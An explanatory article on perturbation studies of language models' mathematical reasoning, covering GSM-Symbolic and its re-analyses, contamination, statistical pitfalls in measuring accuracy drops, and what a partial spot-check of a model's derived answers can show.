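# New instances of familiar procedures: what perturbation studies show about answers that AI models derive

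## Deriving an answer by a known method, and what a checked sample can show

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. People ask these models many questions that have one right answer but probably don't appear in the training text in exactly that form, such as what a particular loan will cost or how thick a particular beam must be. The method for answering them, however, may appear there thousands of times. Perturbation studies examine how reliably models answer such questions. Researchers make a controlled change, called a perturbation, to a problem's numbers, symbols, rules or conditions and see whether the model's accuracy changes.

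The studies matter to anyone who can check only part of a model's work. Suppose an accountant asks a model 1,000 questions, redoes 50 of the answers by hand, finds all 50 right, and wants to trust the other 950. These are derived answers, which the model reaches by working through steps from the question, so a person can check them by redoing or inspecting the steps. Checking a looked-up answer, such as the date of a treaty, requires a record.

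In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many outputs were checked, since a person can check carefully and then change nothing. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI, But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that 52% of the engineers in one survey run quick manual calculations on AI outputs, but this works only for answers that are quick to calculate. The mathematicians behind First Proof, an early-2026 test of AI models on ten unpublished research lemmas, found that other answers can be hard to check. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where a reader easily misses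 them. If people check what is easy to check, the answers they check will differ from the ones they don't, and for that reason alone the accountant's 50 checked answers may be a poor guide to the other 950.

### One coat, four problems

A coat costs 80 pounds after 20% off. What did it cost before? The discount left 80% of the old price, so the old price was 80/0.8 = 100 pounds.

This is an instance, one concrete problem with its particular numbers, names and wording. The procedure is the sequence of steps that solves every problem of this kind. Here, the steps are to work out what fraction of the original price is left after the discount, then divide the discounted price by that fraction. A template is the problem text with blanks, such as "A coat costs P pounds after r% off. What did it cost before?" The answer to this template is P/(1 − r/100).

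In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates of this sort from existing school problems. They gave each blank a range of values and added conditions to keep the problem sensible, often that the answer be a whole number. In the coat template with r = 30, P = 63 meets that condition but P = 64 does not, because 64/0.7 is about 91.43. They also kept the new numbers close in size to the old ones, so that harder arithmetic would be unlikely to cause a wrong answer.

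Three changes to the coat problem give the versions below.

| Version | Problem | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A coat costs 80 pounds after 20% off. What did it cost before? | 80/0.8 | 100 |
| New numbers | A coat costs 63 pounds after 30% off. What did it cost before? | 63/0.7 | 90 |
| New rule | In this shop, "20% off" means dividing the price by 1.2. A coat costs 80 pounds after 20% off. What did it cost before? | 80 × 1.2 | 96 |
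| Method defeated | A coat costs 80 pounds before a 20% discount. What did it cost before the discount? | none | 80 |

A correct answer to the original problem is weak evidence that the model carried out the procedure, because the problem may have been in its training data. *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (2026), for example, prints a question about a jacket that sells for $80 after a 20% discount, along with the answer, $100. A model could also reach $100 by mistakenly reading "20%" as $20 and adding it to $80.

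Changing the numbers rules out both of those routes. Remembering the answer to the jacket problem doesn't give the new correct answer, 90, and adding 30 to 63 gives 93. Researchers call this a simple perturbation, a change after which the original method still solves the problem. It tests whether the model can apply the procedure to values it didn't learn along with the answer. Number-swapping studies make many changes of this kind.

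The new rule tests whether a model's steps work only for the ordinary meaning of "20% off", which could be true even of a model that handles every ordinary discount. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call a familiar task under unusual rules a counterfactual task, and their standard example is addition in base nine. They hold that the general reasoning procedure stays the same and only the mapping from inputs to outputs changes. For the coat, whether this is true depends on how generally the procedure is described. "Find out what the shop did to the price, then undo it" still works under the new rule, but "divide by one minus the discount" does not, and a model that had learned only the narrower procedure would answer 100.

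A common mistake on the original coat problem is to add 20% back onto the sale price, which gives 96. In the odd shop 96 is correct, so a right answer there is informative only if the model also gets the original right. A wrong answer may mean only that the model missed the rule. Wu and colleagues therefore add a much easier control question that depends on the same rule. Here it could be what a 120-pound coat costs after "20% off" (100 pounds in the odd shop, 96 in an ordinary one).

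In the last version the wording barely changes, but the original method no longer solves the problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls such an edit a hard perturbation. A model that carries out the discount procedure flawlessly will wrongly answer 100. This version tests whether the model checks that its method applies before using it. The other three can't test that, because undoing the discount is correct in all of them. The coat problem is a cleaner case than most, because anyone who reads it properly can answer it. The hard perturbations in *MATH-Perturb* also require deeper mathematics than the originals, so a model can fail them through lack of skill as well as lack of judgement.

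Success on a later one of the four versions does not imply success on the earlier ones. A model that just repeats the stated price gets the last version right and the other three wrong.

### Exchangeability

Whether 50 right answers are evidence about the other 950 depends on a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. A set of outcomes is exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however they are reordered. Suppose each of the accountant's 1,000 answers is a slip of paper marked "right" or "wrong", and all the slips are in one urn. If she shakes the urn and draws 50, every order of the slips is equally likely, and nothing sets the 50 she draws apart from the 950 she leaves. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, list random draws without replacement from a finite collection, like the accountant's, among the standard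 ways the condition arises.

A random draw lets her calculate what the sample shows without a theory of how the model works. If 100 of the 1,000 slips were marked "wrong", 50 random draws would miss all of them only about 0.45% of the time, so 50 right answers are strong evidence against an error rate of 10%.

Now suppose she checked the first 50 answers to come in instead of a random sample. Those were all about discounts, and the rest concern loans and tax bands. She then has to judge whether the two groups are alike in ways that affect the model's chance of a right answer. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) states that past measurements can inform the future, in probabilistic ways, if one believes that the future is exchangeable with the past. Bruno de Finetti, the probabilist who made exchangeability central to the theory of induction, held that the likeness between cases matters to the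 reasoning only as far as it influences somebody's judgement of the probabilities (quoted in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*). Two problems can look nearly identical on paper and still give a model very different chances of a right answer. The problem that asks for the coat's price before its discount belongs to such a pair.

Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent, and checking one case gives information about the next only if they are dependent. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) has an example with coins that also applies to answers. Suppose a model either has a procedure and gets 90% of its instances right, or lacks it and gets 10% right, and the accountant thinks the two equally likely. Before any check, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The chance of two right answers in a row is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. So after one right answer, the chance that the next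 is right rises to 0.41/0.5, or 82%. This inference depends on both instances using the same procedure. It doesn't help her with an instance of another procedure unless the model's grasp of one is correlated with its grasp of the other.

Her checked and unchecked answers may be exchangeable as instances, as procedures, or not at all. If they are exchangeable only as instances, right answers about discounts can represent unchecked answers about discounts, but she knows nothing yet about answers about loans. De Finetti studied this condition, in which order is irrelevant within each group of cases but not across groups, and called it partial exchangeability. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) reports that he saw it as a type of reasoning by analogy. If her answers are exchangeable as procedures, the procedures she checked can also represent procedures she never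 checked. The answers might not be exchangeable even within one procedure, for instance because the problems she checked were in the model's training data and the others were not.

### Problems, working and contamination

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released one of them, GSM8K, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps to solve, nearly all of them basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. One problem uses the same procedure as the coat example. As reprinted in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), it says that Kyle paid $19.50 for a book at 25% off, so the original price was $26. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025)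 includes a variant that leaves out the discount, which makes the problem unsolvable. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a template, so researchers who want templates have to build them. They also estimate that under 2% of the problems contain breaking errors, which matter much more when evaluating a model that scores 98% than one that scores 60%.

MATH is the harder collection. It contains 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, each with a worked solution (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). Most of the problems require problem-solving techniques beyond the direct use of school mathematics. The final answer goes in a marked box so that a program can grade it. Huang and colleagues note that the best models had passed 90% on MATH by early 2025. We can now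 learn little from a high score on the unchanged problems alone.

Models usually write out their working on such problems before they give the final answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece added to the input for the next, so the written steps serve as scratch paper. Once the model has written "80 pounds is 80% of the old price", only a division remains. A person can also inspect the steps, whereas automatic grading of the final answer ignores them. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. For example, the sum 80 + 20 = 100 would pass automatic grading even though it treats 20% as 20 pounds. An accountant who reads the working would catch the error, so her 50 checks may be better evidence than 50 marks from a grading program.

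Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) explain in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that it can inflate a score and lead people to overestimate how well the model generalizes. It ranges from exact copies of test problems to what Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call semantic duplicates, which differ in wording and setting but share the same logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts any data from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark.

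Developers filter test problems out of their training data, mostly by searching for shared strings of words or characters. This finds copies but misses most rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they found in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

By their definition, the question about Kyle's book would seem to be a semantic duplicate of the coat question, and so would every other instance of the coat template. This makes contamination hard to tell apart from learning a method. By the same standard, a pupil who has done forty discount exercises is "contaminated" for the forty-first. Such duplicates spoil the test for somebody who wants to find out whether a model can work out a method for itself. They matter less to the accountant with a stack of discount questions, provided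 that the questions she leaves unchecked are as familiar to the model as the ones she checked.

These studies usually measure the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on the changed ones, in percentage points. A model that solves 90% of the originals and 81% of the changed problems has a drop of 9 points, or a relative loss of 10%. If the outcomes on original and changed problems were exchangeable, like draws from the urn, the expected drop would be zero. A researcher can test this by shuffling the labels "original" and "changed" at random many times and counting how often the recomputed drop is at least as large as the real one. Angelopoulos and colleagues set out the general form of this permutation test. If the shuffled drops are rarely that large, that is evidence against exchangeability, but the test doesn't identify the cause. Contamination of the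 originals could produce the drop, and so could a change that made the problems harder. A drop near zero is evidence only about the kind of change the researchers made. For example, a model could keep its full accuracy on a thousand coat problems with new numbers and still wrongly answer 100 when the 80 pounds was the price before the discount.

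## Changing only the numbers in simple word problems

A model that has learned a procedure, and not only the answers to particular problems, should do about as well when the numbers change. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on 25 models, using templates made from 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems. Most did worse on the new numbers. Other researchers have since reanalysed the results, re-run the test and built new tests, but disagree about how much of the drop is real.

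### Building a template

In one of the 100 problems, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The tube must hold 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

In the published template, the woman's name and the numbers are blanks. The blocks, animals and rings can each number from 5 to 100, the balls from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, and the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. A program fills the blanks with random values that meet these conditions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) quote one of these problems in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, with 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, which leaves 90 balls. They also quote the answer of a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. The model added the first three numbers and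 got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from that sum, instead of the sum from the total, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error.

A mistake in a template could spoil every problem made from it, so Mirzadeh and colleagues ran several checks. A program confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template's text, and that those values met the template's conditions and gave the original answer. People read ten random instances of each template. After testing the models, the researchers reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

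They made 50 instances of each of the 100 templates and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 sets of 100. Each set has one instance of every template, so it requires the same 100 procedures as the original questions.

### The 2024 results

Of the 25 models, 21 were open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four were OpenAI's. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, followed by the question.

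Scores varied considerably from set to set. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the 50 new sets. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% on the originals to an average of 82.1% on the new sets, and Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, barely changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%.

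Names mattered less than numbers. When the researchers changed only the names of people, places, foods and currencies, the original score lay close to the centre of the new ones. Changing the numbers pushed the average down and widened the spread, and changing both pushed it further. (The losses of up to 65% for which the study is also known come from a different experiment, which added irrelevant remarks to the problems.)

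Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some of the original problems may have been in the training data, and the models may match a question to similar ones they have seen instead of reasoning it out. All of these models are now out of date, but the results are still useful because other researchers have examined them the most closely.

### How much spread chance produces

Chance alone could produce a 15-point gap between sets, even when every set needs the same procedures. A model that is right 80% of the time on every question won't get exactly 80 out of 100 on every set. Its scores will have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will usually be about 18 points apart. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a statistics tutorial by Desi Ivanova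 and two co-authors, makes this calculation for the models in the study and finds that chance would produce more spread than Mirzadeh and colleagues saw. Gemma2-9B's scores, for instance, had a standard deviation of only about 3 points.

The likely reason is that the templates differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves 60 of the templates and solves the other 40 half of the time. Its average is still 80%, but only those 40 add variation, so the standard deviation falls to √(40 × 0.25), or about 3.2, which is close to the real models' results. For the accountant with 1,000 answers, this is more useful than the size of the gap, because it suggests that a model's errors are concentrated in certain procedures and that she could find them by checking a few instances of each procedure.

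In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this misses their point. They argue that someone who truly understands a grade-school question should get every version of it right, so there should be no spread apart from the occasional slip. Gemma2-9B, however, sometimes failed a renamed version of a problem whose original it had solved. I think both sides are right, because the spread is what chance produces in a model that is unreliable on some templates, and Mirzadeh and colleagues object to that unreliability.

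### Whether the drop is real

The harder dispute is about the average score. The 50 new sets give a good estimate of how a model does on new numbers, but its score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, that score could easily be 4 points too high or too low. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores, and found a significant difference for nearly every model.

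The ICLR Blogposts tutorial treats both scores as uncertain and finds a significant difference (one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time) for only four of the 25 models. Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 did worse on the new numbers, and Llama-3-8B did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the tutorial's assumptions.

Two of those four results are probably copying errors. In the original table of results, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version (the same model with extra training to follow instructions) have exactly the same score on the new numbers, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation. Yet they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also share a score. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, the basic versions came out very differently:

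| Model (basic version) | Drop in the 2024 table | Drop in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 24.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | −13.6 (a gain) | 7.6 |

These are the largest drop and the largest gain in the 2024 table. On the problems with new numbers, the two runs differ most (by 18 to 27 points) for four base models whose scores are the same as those of their instruction-tuned versions. For every other model, the runs differ by no more than about 8 points.

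Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the 21 open models and analysed the answers one by one. Their method, a mixed model, deals with a problem that simple averages hide. A model answers 51 versions of the toy problem, counting the original, and if it finds the toy problem hard it will tend to fail many of them together. Those 51 answers are much weaker evidence than 51 answers to unrelated problems. The mixed model therefore gives every template its own level of difficulty:

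log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × changed + u

Here p is the chance of a right answer, so p / (1 − p) is the odds. The variable "changed" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The random effect u differs for each template and is positive for easy ones and negative for hard ones. The coefficient b measures how much changing the problem shifts the odds, after allowing for the template's difficulty. To estimate how far b might be off, the researchers refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates picked at random with repeats allowed.

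The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. Testing 20 models at the 5% level should give about one false positive even if changing the numbers has no effect, and after a standard correction for multiple testing, only Phi-2's change remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. In the mixed-effects model, its odds of solving a given template fell to 0.23 times their original value, so if Phi-2 solved a template 90% of the time with the original numbers, it would solve it about 67% of the time with new ones.

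The other models may also have lost accuracy. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points, but 100 original problems are too few to distinguish a 5-point drop from chance in any one model. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, which fell by 5 points, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of a correct answer runs from a cut of nearly two-thirds to a small improvement. But the 19 drops aren't independent evidence of a decline, because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those happen to have convenient numbers, all the models will look worse on the new versions. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial tries to allow for related models by choosing seven from different families or sizes, and finds weak evidence of an overall decline.

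### Larger numbers

The new numbers were less convenient. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial points out that the toy template can't produce the original toy problem, because the template's totals start at 100 and its answers at 85, while the original total was 62 and the original answer was 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the ranges close to the original values but widened them somewhat to get enough instances that met the conditions.

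Długosz and colleagues compared all the integers in the original and new problems using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, which means that for some number, the share of integers at or below it is 12 percentage points higher in the original problems than in the new ones.

To test whether this mattered, they scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its integers. The original toy problem scores about 5.1 and the version with 238 toys about 7.4. When they added this score to the mixed model, four of the eight models with a significant drop no longer had one: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2B, the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

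A drop in accuracy may remain even if it is no longer statistically significant after the correction for larger numbers. For Gemma-2B, changing the problem multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.42 before the correction and by 0.49 after it, a small difference. For Phi-3.5-mini, the multiplier rose from 0.33 to 0.59. Larger numbers seem to explain much of the loss in some models and little of it in others.

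Two rough estimates suggest that arithmetic errors explain part of the drop in accuracy. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial measured how often models add numbers correctly and applied the results to the toy template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right about 82% of the time with the published ranges, and about 87% with ranges around the original values. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, although a single template may not be typical. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9B wrote in its working and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K, compared with 98.3% on the new numbers. If a solution has four equations and one wrong equation makes the answer wrong, this difference accounts for only about 2 points of the model's 7.9-point drop.

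Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic slips shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. That matters for the debate about whether models reason, but a wrong answer is just as bad for an accountant when the mistake was in the addition. The finding does give her a second way to sort questions, by the size of their numbers. If a model makes more mistakes with large numbers, she should check some questions that contain them, rather than assume that results from small numbers also apply to large ones.

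### Different models fail in different ways

Długosz and colleagues also used four other prompt formats to test the eight models that had a significant drop. One format reworded the worked examples in the prompt, another set them out under headings for the given quantities and the quantity to find, and the other two turned them into Python programs in different styles. If a drop disappears in one format but not in another, that difference is a clue to its cause.

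Phi-2's drop remained in both ordinary-language formats (17 points in the structured one) but was no longer significant when the model wrote programs, which leave the arithmetic to the computer. The researchers conclude that its trouble is mostly with arithmetic, but one of its quoted answers doesn't fit this very well. The problem described a six-hour car hire in which the later hours cost twice as much as the first paid hour. Phi-2 doubled the price every hour and continued past the fortieth hour.

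Gemma-2B still showed the drop when the examples were only reworded, but not when it had to list the given quantities first. This would make sense if the model tends to lose track of which number belongs to which object. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B showed the drop only in the original format, and large numbers didn't explain it. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that these two models repeat patterns from their training data. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples and to 16% with the structured ones. It often gave no answer, apparently because it couldn't handle the unfamiliar format and the mathematics together.

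The researchers call these diagnoses hypotheses, and they rest on fairly small differences, but they do count against any single explanation of the 2024 drops. All 20 models in the re-run have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was at the frontier even in 2024. The researchers left out GPT-4o and OpenAI's other models because of cost and technical constraints, so the results don't show whether the strongest models do worse when the numbers change.

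### Newer models, and two results that clash

Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models and got very different results. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model from Anthropic. Accuracy fell 1.3 points, from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the new versions. Kutakh also had the model write programs instead of reasoning in words. The drop was 1.7 points when it wrote one program per problem and 1.4 when it wrote and ran code step by step. Writing programs had helped Phi-2 a great deal, but Haiku 4.5 rarely gets grade-school arithmetic wrong, so it had little to gain.

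In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested three larger open models and reported drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K. The drops were 0 to 3.4 points on MAWPS and MultiArith, two older collections of shorter and more regular problems.

To avoid handmade templates, Barker and colleagues had GPT-OSS, one of the three models, write a formula for each problem, and a program checked that the formula gave the original answer. GPT-OSS then proposed new numbers, the program calculated the new answer from the formula, and GPT-OSS listed the words in the problem that had to change. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. The formula is a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2. With a = 30 and d = 5, the answer becomes 36, and "half as many" in the text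 becomes "a fifth as many".

New numbers alone are unlikely to have lowered one current model's score by 1 point and another's by 26 on much the same kind of problem. Some of the gap could come from differences between the models, and some from Haiku 4.5 having trained on the altered problems, since the GSM-Symbolic problems were public before its training data ended. But two features of the Barker study would produce a drop even in a model that handled the new numbers as well as the original ones.

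### Selecting on first success

Barker and colleagues changed only problems that GPT-OSS had already answered correctly, then measured each drop from 100%. This seems a fair way to test whether a model that can solve a problem can still solve it with other numbers, but the drop can overstate the effect of changing the numbers, because a model that is sometimes right by luck will have answered some of the originals correctly that way and may not be lucky again on the new versions.

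Three hypothetical models each get 900 out of 1,000 problems right, and changing the numbers has no effect on any of them. The last two columns show what happens to the problems they got right the first time.

| How the model gets to 90% | Right on the originals | Of those, right again with new numbers | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every problem | 900 | 810 | 10 points |
| Always right on 800, right half the time on 200 | 900 | 850 | 5.6 points |
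| Always right on 900, always wrong on 100 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The first model seems to lose 10 points because the researcher has thrown away the 100 problems it got wrong. With new numbers, it would have got 90 of those right, exactly making up the loss. In general, if p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, the apparent drop is 1 − (average of p²)/(average of p). The drop can't exceed the model's ordinary error rate, which it reaches only when the model is equally unreliable on every problem.

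In Kutakh's results, Haiku 4.5 solved 979 of 1,000 problems with the original numbers. With new numbers, it failed 18 of those 979 and solved 5 of the 21 it had originally failed, for a net loss of 13 problems, or 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the problems it had originally solved would give a loss of 18 out of 979, or 1.8 points.

The effect could be bigger for GPT-OSS. It got 94.25% of the original GSM8K problems right, so if the problems that Barker and colleagues kept are typical of the rest, selection could account for up to 5.75 of its 12.16 points. At least 6.4 points would then need another explanation.

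The 100% is GPT-OSS's score. For the other two models, the table compares accuracy on the changed problems with their own scores on the originals.

| Model | All 2,000 originals (%) | 732 changed problems (%) | Reported drop | Drop from own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.35 | 74.18 | 25.82 | 7.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 82.95 | 80.60 | 19.40 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.25 | 87.84 | 12.16 | 6.41 |

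The figures in the last column are probably too low, because problems that GPT-OSS solves are likely to be easier than average for other models too. On MAWPS, DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on the full set of originals and 96.6% on the changed problems, so selecting problems that GPT-OSS had solved made the test easier by more than the new numbers made it harder. The true drops on GSM8K probably lie between the last two columns. A better baseline would be each model's accuracy on the originals of those 732 problems, with GPT-OSS answering them again.

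The selected figure is still useful to the accountant because it estimates how likely a model is to be right on another instance after it has been right on one. Haiku 4.5 was right on the other instance in 961 of 979 cases (98%) after a right answer, and in 5 of 21 cases (24%) after a wrong one. So a single checked answer was very informative about other instances of the same template. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates and a few bad templates could account for most of the failures. The figure is misleading only if someone assumes that the new numbers caused the remaining 2% of answers to be wrong.

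### Wrong answer keys

Some of the changed problems in the Barker study may also have the wrong official answer. This can happen when a quantity appears twice in a problem. Barker and colleagues give the example of chairs that hold two people each and a later sentence that mentions "two people" again. If only the first mention changes, the text no longer matches the formula, and a model that correctly solves the problem as written will be marked wrong.

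Barker and colleagues know about this risk and filter for it with automatic checks. Only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems (39%) passed, compared with 94% on MAWPS and 96% on MultiArith. The drops are large on the collection where the method had the most trouble. Undetected errors would explain that pattern. Barker and colleagues prefer another explanation that also fits, which is that GSM8K's longer and more varied problems are harder to solve reliably. Somebody could tell these explanations apart by reading the 89 changed problems that GPT-OSS got wrong.

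Because of how the problems were selected, any such errors exaggerate the measured drop in accuracy. Most original problems with a wrong key are excluded, because GPT-OSS is unlikely to have given the same wrong answer, but changed problems with a wrong key stay in and count as failures. If 5% of the new keys were wrong, a perfect model would show a drop of about 5 points.

Handmade collections also have bad answer keys, but those tend to distort comparisons less. In one problem from Kutakh's study, Pat wants to fill a flower bed 111 feet long. The flowers grow 12 inches wide, she needs to leave 1.5 feet between plants, she already has 17, and each new one costs $6. Haiku 4.5 kept answering about $162, whatever method it used. That answer allows each plant a foot of ground plus a 1.5-foot gap, which makes room for 44 plants. The official answer is $342, which comes from dividing 111 by 1.5,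 as if the plants had no width. Kutakh counts the problem as a failure of understanding, while allowing that it may be ambiguous, but the model's reading seems more natural. A key like this lowers the score on both the original and the new versions, so it adds little or nothing to the drop between them.

The Barker study's method of collecting answers may also be flawed. Gemma4 scored 81% on the original GSM8K problems, but Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 90% on the GSM8K test set for Gemma2-27B, a smaller model from two generations earlier. Barker and colleagues warn that some models produced long outputs that were cut off or hard to read automatically, and a program would mark those as wrong.

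I would put more weight on Kutakh's small drop than on the large ones, at least for short problems with handmade templates. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) re-ran the test in March 2026 on models including Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the benchmark as saturated, which fits with this view. But a small average drop can still hide a procedure on which accuracy depends heavily on the numbers.

### Alice's brother

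Suppose Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made four versions of this problem with different values of N and M, none larger than 7. The only arithmetic needed is adding 1 to a single-digit number.

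The researchers asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 each question 60 times. It was right almost every time on the fourth version of the problem and almost never on the third. This held whether the prompt asked for careful thought, asked for only the answer, or just specified a format. Chance can't explain a difference that large over 60 attempts per version. Selecting the first success can't explain it either, because the researchers reported every version, including the failures.

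To test whether GPT-4 had trouble with one part of the problem, such as family relationships or counting, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models solved all of these, and their accuracy didn't swing from one version to another. The last question has the same answer as the original, but the models couldn't reliably combine the skills the original requires, which are taking the brother's point of view and counting Alice among his sisters.

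The swings also appeared in related problems, including one that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. Reasoning models, which have extra training in working through problems at length before they answer, did better on average. But o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still did much better on some versions than on others. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well no longer fail in the same ways, partly because the Alice problem is now well known. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs of this when they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions published before and after the model's release. They also showed that training on Alice problems could raise Llama 3.1 8B from near-zero to strong performance across the versions.

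A procedure like this is the worst case for the accountant. Her plan to check a few instances of each procedure works if those instances are like the ones she doesn't check. She could have checked GPT-4 on the fourth version of the Alice problem 60 times, found nearly every answer right, and then trusted its answers to the third version, which were nearly always wrong. She would hardly have noticed the problem in an average over many templates, because if one template in 100 went from always right to always wrong when its numbers changed, overall accuracy would drop by only one percentage point.

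## Changing the numbers and symbols in advanced mathematics

Advanced mathematics uses longer and rarer procedures than grade-school word problems do. A longer procedure gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and a model that encountered a problem only once or twice in training may have learned the answer without the method. For either reason, accuracy could fall further when the numbers change than it does on grade-school problems.

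### Counting only the problems a model always solves

In an early test, *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) reported very large drops in accuracy. They rewrote problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, as programs that pick random inputs, write the problem's text around them and calculate the answer. One original problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. For a word of n letters with two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n, which is 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program replaces SIXTEEN with made-up words of 6 to 16 letters.

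Running every program once produces a snapshot, a full set of new instances. The researchers made three snapshots and counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new instances right. GPT-4 solved the original SIXTEEN problem but only one of its three new instances, so it got no credit. It solved 25.98% of the 5,000 original test problems but only 10.82% in all four versions, a relative loss of 58%. That was the smallest loss of any model tested, and the largest was 80%.

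A model can show the same relative loss as GPT-4 without having memorised any answers. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving any version of 34.6% of the problems, and no chance on the rest. Changing the numbers has no effect on its chance of solving a problem. It will solve 0.346 × 0.75, or 26%, of the originals, but all four versions of only 0.346 × 0.75⁴, or 11%, which is a relative loss of 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. Selecting problems on one success inflated the drops in the Barker study, and requiring four successes inflates the drop more.

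This imaginary model doesn't fit all the evidence. Its loss would be 25% with one snapshot, 44% with two and 58% with three, whereas Srivastava and colleagues found that the loss was close to its final value after one. Either memorised originals or luck would produce that pattern. For example, a model that always solves 10.8% of the problems and has a 17% chance of solving each of the others would also solve 26% of the originals, and its losses would be 48%, 57% and 58%. The measure picks up every kind of unreliability and doesn't distinguish between them.

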